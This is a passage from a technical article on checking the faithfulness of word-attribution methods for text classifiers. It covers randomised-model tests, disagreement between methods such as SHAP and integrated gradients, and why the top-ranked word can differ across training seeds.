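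Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that the methods beat random scores on the randomised classifiers. With BERT on SST-2, they had to remove 26% of the tokens on average in KernelSHAP's order to change the prediction, compared with 49% in random order. But a classifier with random weights still computes its output from the words, so a faithful method should find the words that affect that output. The result is therefore not evidence that the methods are unfaithful, though it is a good reason to compare deletion scores with those of a randomised model.

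Whether a map has changed can also depend on the measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomising the last three layers of an image classifier still had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but a measure of their structural similarity fell to around 0.5.

A related check is to explain a different class for the same text. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that raw attention weights and two related methods ranked the tokens almost identically whichever class they were supposed to explain. Such a ranking can't show that "superb" supports "favourable" and not "unfavourable". An unsigned score can have the same limitation even when it is correct. For example, if one class has the logit z and the other −z, the gradient norm is the same for both.

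Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness. A faulty method that gave every word the score belonging to the word before it would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights changed, but the maps would always highlight the wrong word.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often rank words differently for the same text and model. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found particularly low agreement for a transformer. For two example texts, the average Kendall correlations between methods were 0.01 and 0.05. Kendall's measure is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.01 means that they agree on 50.5%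 of pairs.

Those figures don't show how often the methods disagree about the top word. Two methods could both rank "superb" first and still have a low rank correlation if they ordered the neutral words at random.

More recent results on SST-2 are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 sparse autoencoder features instead of words. Two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, but the weights of a probe, a small classifier trained on the features, were largely uncorrelated with all three. Both gradient-based methods start from the model's slopes, so a majority vote rejecting the probe weights would wrongly treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

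In the planted-token tests on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline had equally low precision. A researcher who used one to check the other could easily have mistaken their agreement for evidence that the explanation was correct.

The dispute over attention weights was also about agreement between methods. Some researchers rejected attention as an explanation because it correlated poorly with other scores, and others defended their own versions of attention because those correlated better. *Order in the Court* (2021) objects to both arguments, since correlation with another method measures quality only if the correct ranking is known. Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong either, since methods such as the gradient norm and leave-one-out measure different things.

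### When a different top word is correct

The top word can change from seed to seed even when the scoring method is sound, because equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words. In the earlier bag-of-words example, "superb" and "performance" always occurred together and both started at zero, so each ended with a weight of 1.47. Training gives them identical updates, so any difference between their starting weights remains. If "superb" starts at 0.8 and "performance" at −0.8, they end at 2.27 and 0.67. If another seed swaps the starting weights, the final weights swap too.

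Both classifiers give a text containing "superb" and "performance" a probability of 0.95. The top word has 77% of the total score in each, but it is "superb" in the first classifier and "performance" in the second. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.66 in the first and to 0.91 in the second. The top word changed because the classifiers differ, and both maps are faithful.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are so closely correlated that equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (ranking every pair) all at once. With two interchangeable features, the order flips in half of the retrainings. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting such features as tied. The average describes what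 this kind of training tends to produce, but it can't explain why a particular classifier rejected a particular text, because that classifier may rely almost entirely on one of the tied words.

Madsen and colleagues also warn that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. They respond by using the same list of concepts and the same baseline for every model they train. This makes explanations of different models easier to compare, but the models may still rely on different words.

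Deleting the word from the text and rerunning each classifier helps show why its score changes. If the effect of deleting "superb" rises and falls with its score from seed to seed, the classifiers differ. If the effect is the same in every classifier while the score varies, the explanation method is the more likely cause, although that conclusion should wait until redundant words have been deleted together.

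Stable scores need the same check. In the experiment by Loncour and colleagues, the correlation was 0.7 for sentences without "John", even though no remaining word determined the label. In one model after another, the scores tended to be higher at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Stable scores can also correctly show a stable fault in the classifier. If "online" appears mostly in technology articles in the training data, classifiers trained with many different seeds may all learn to depend on it, and it may come first in every map of a business article they misclassify.
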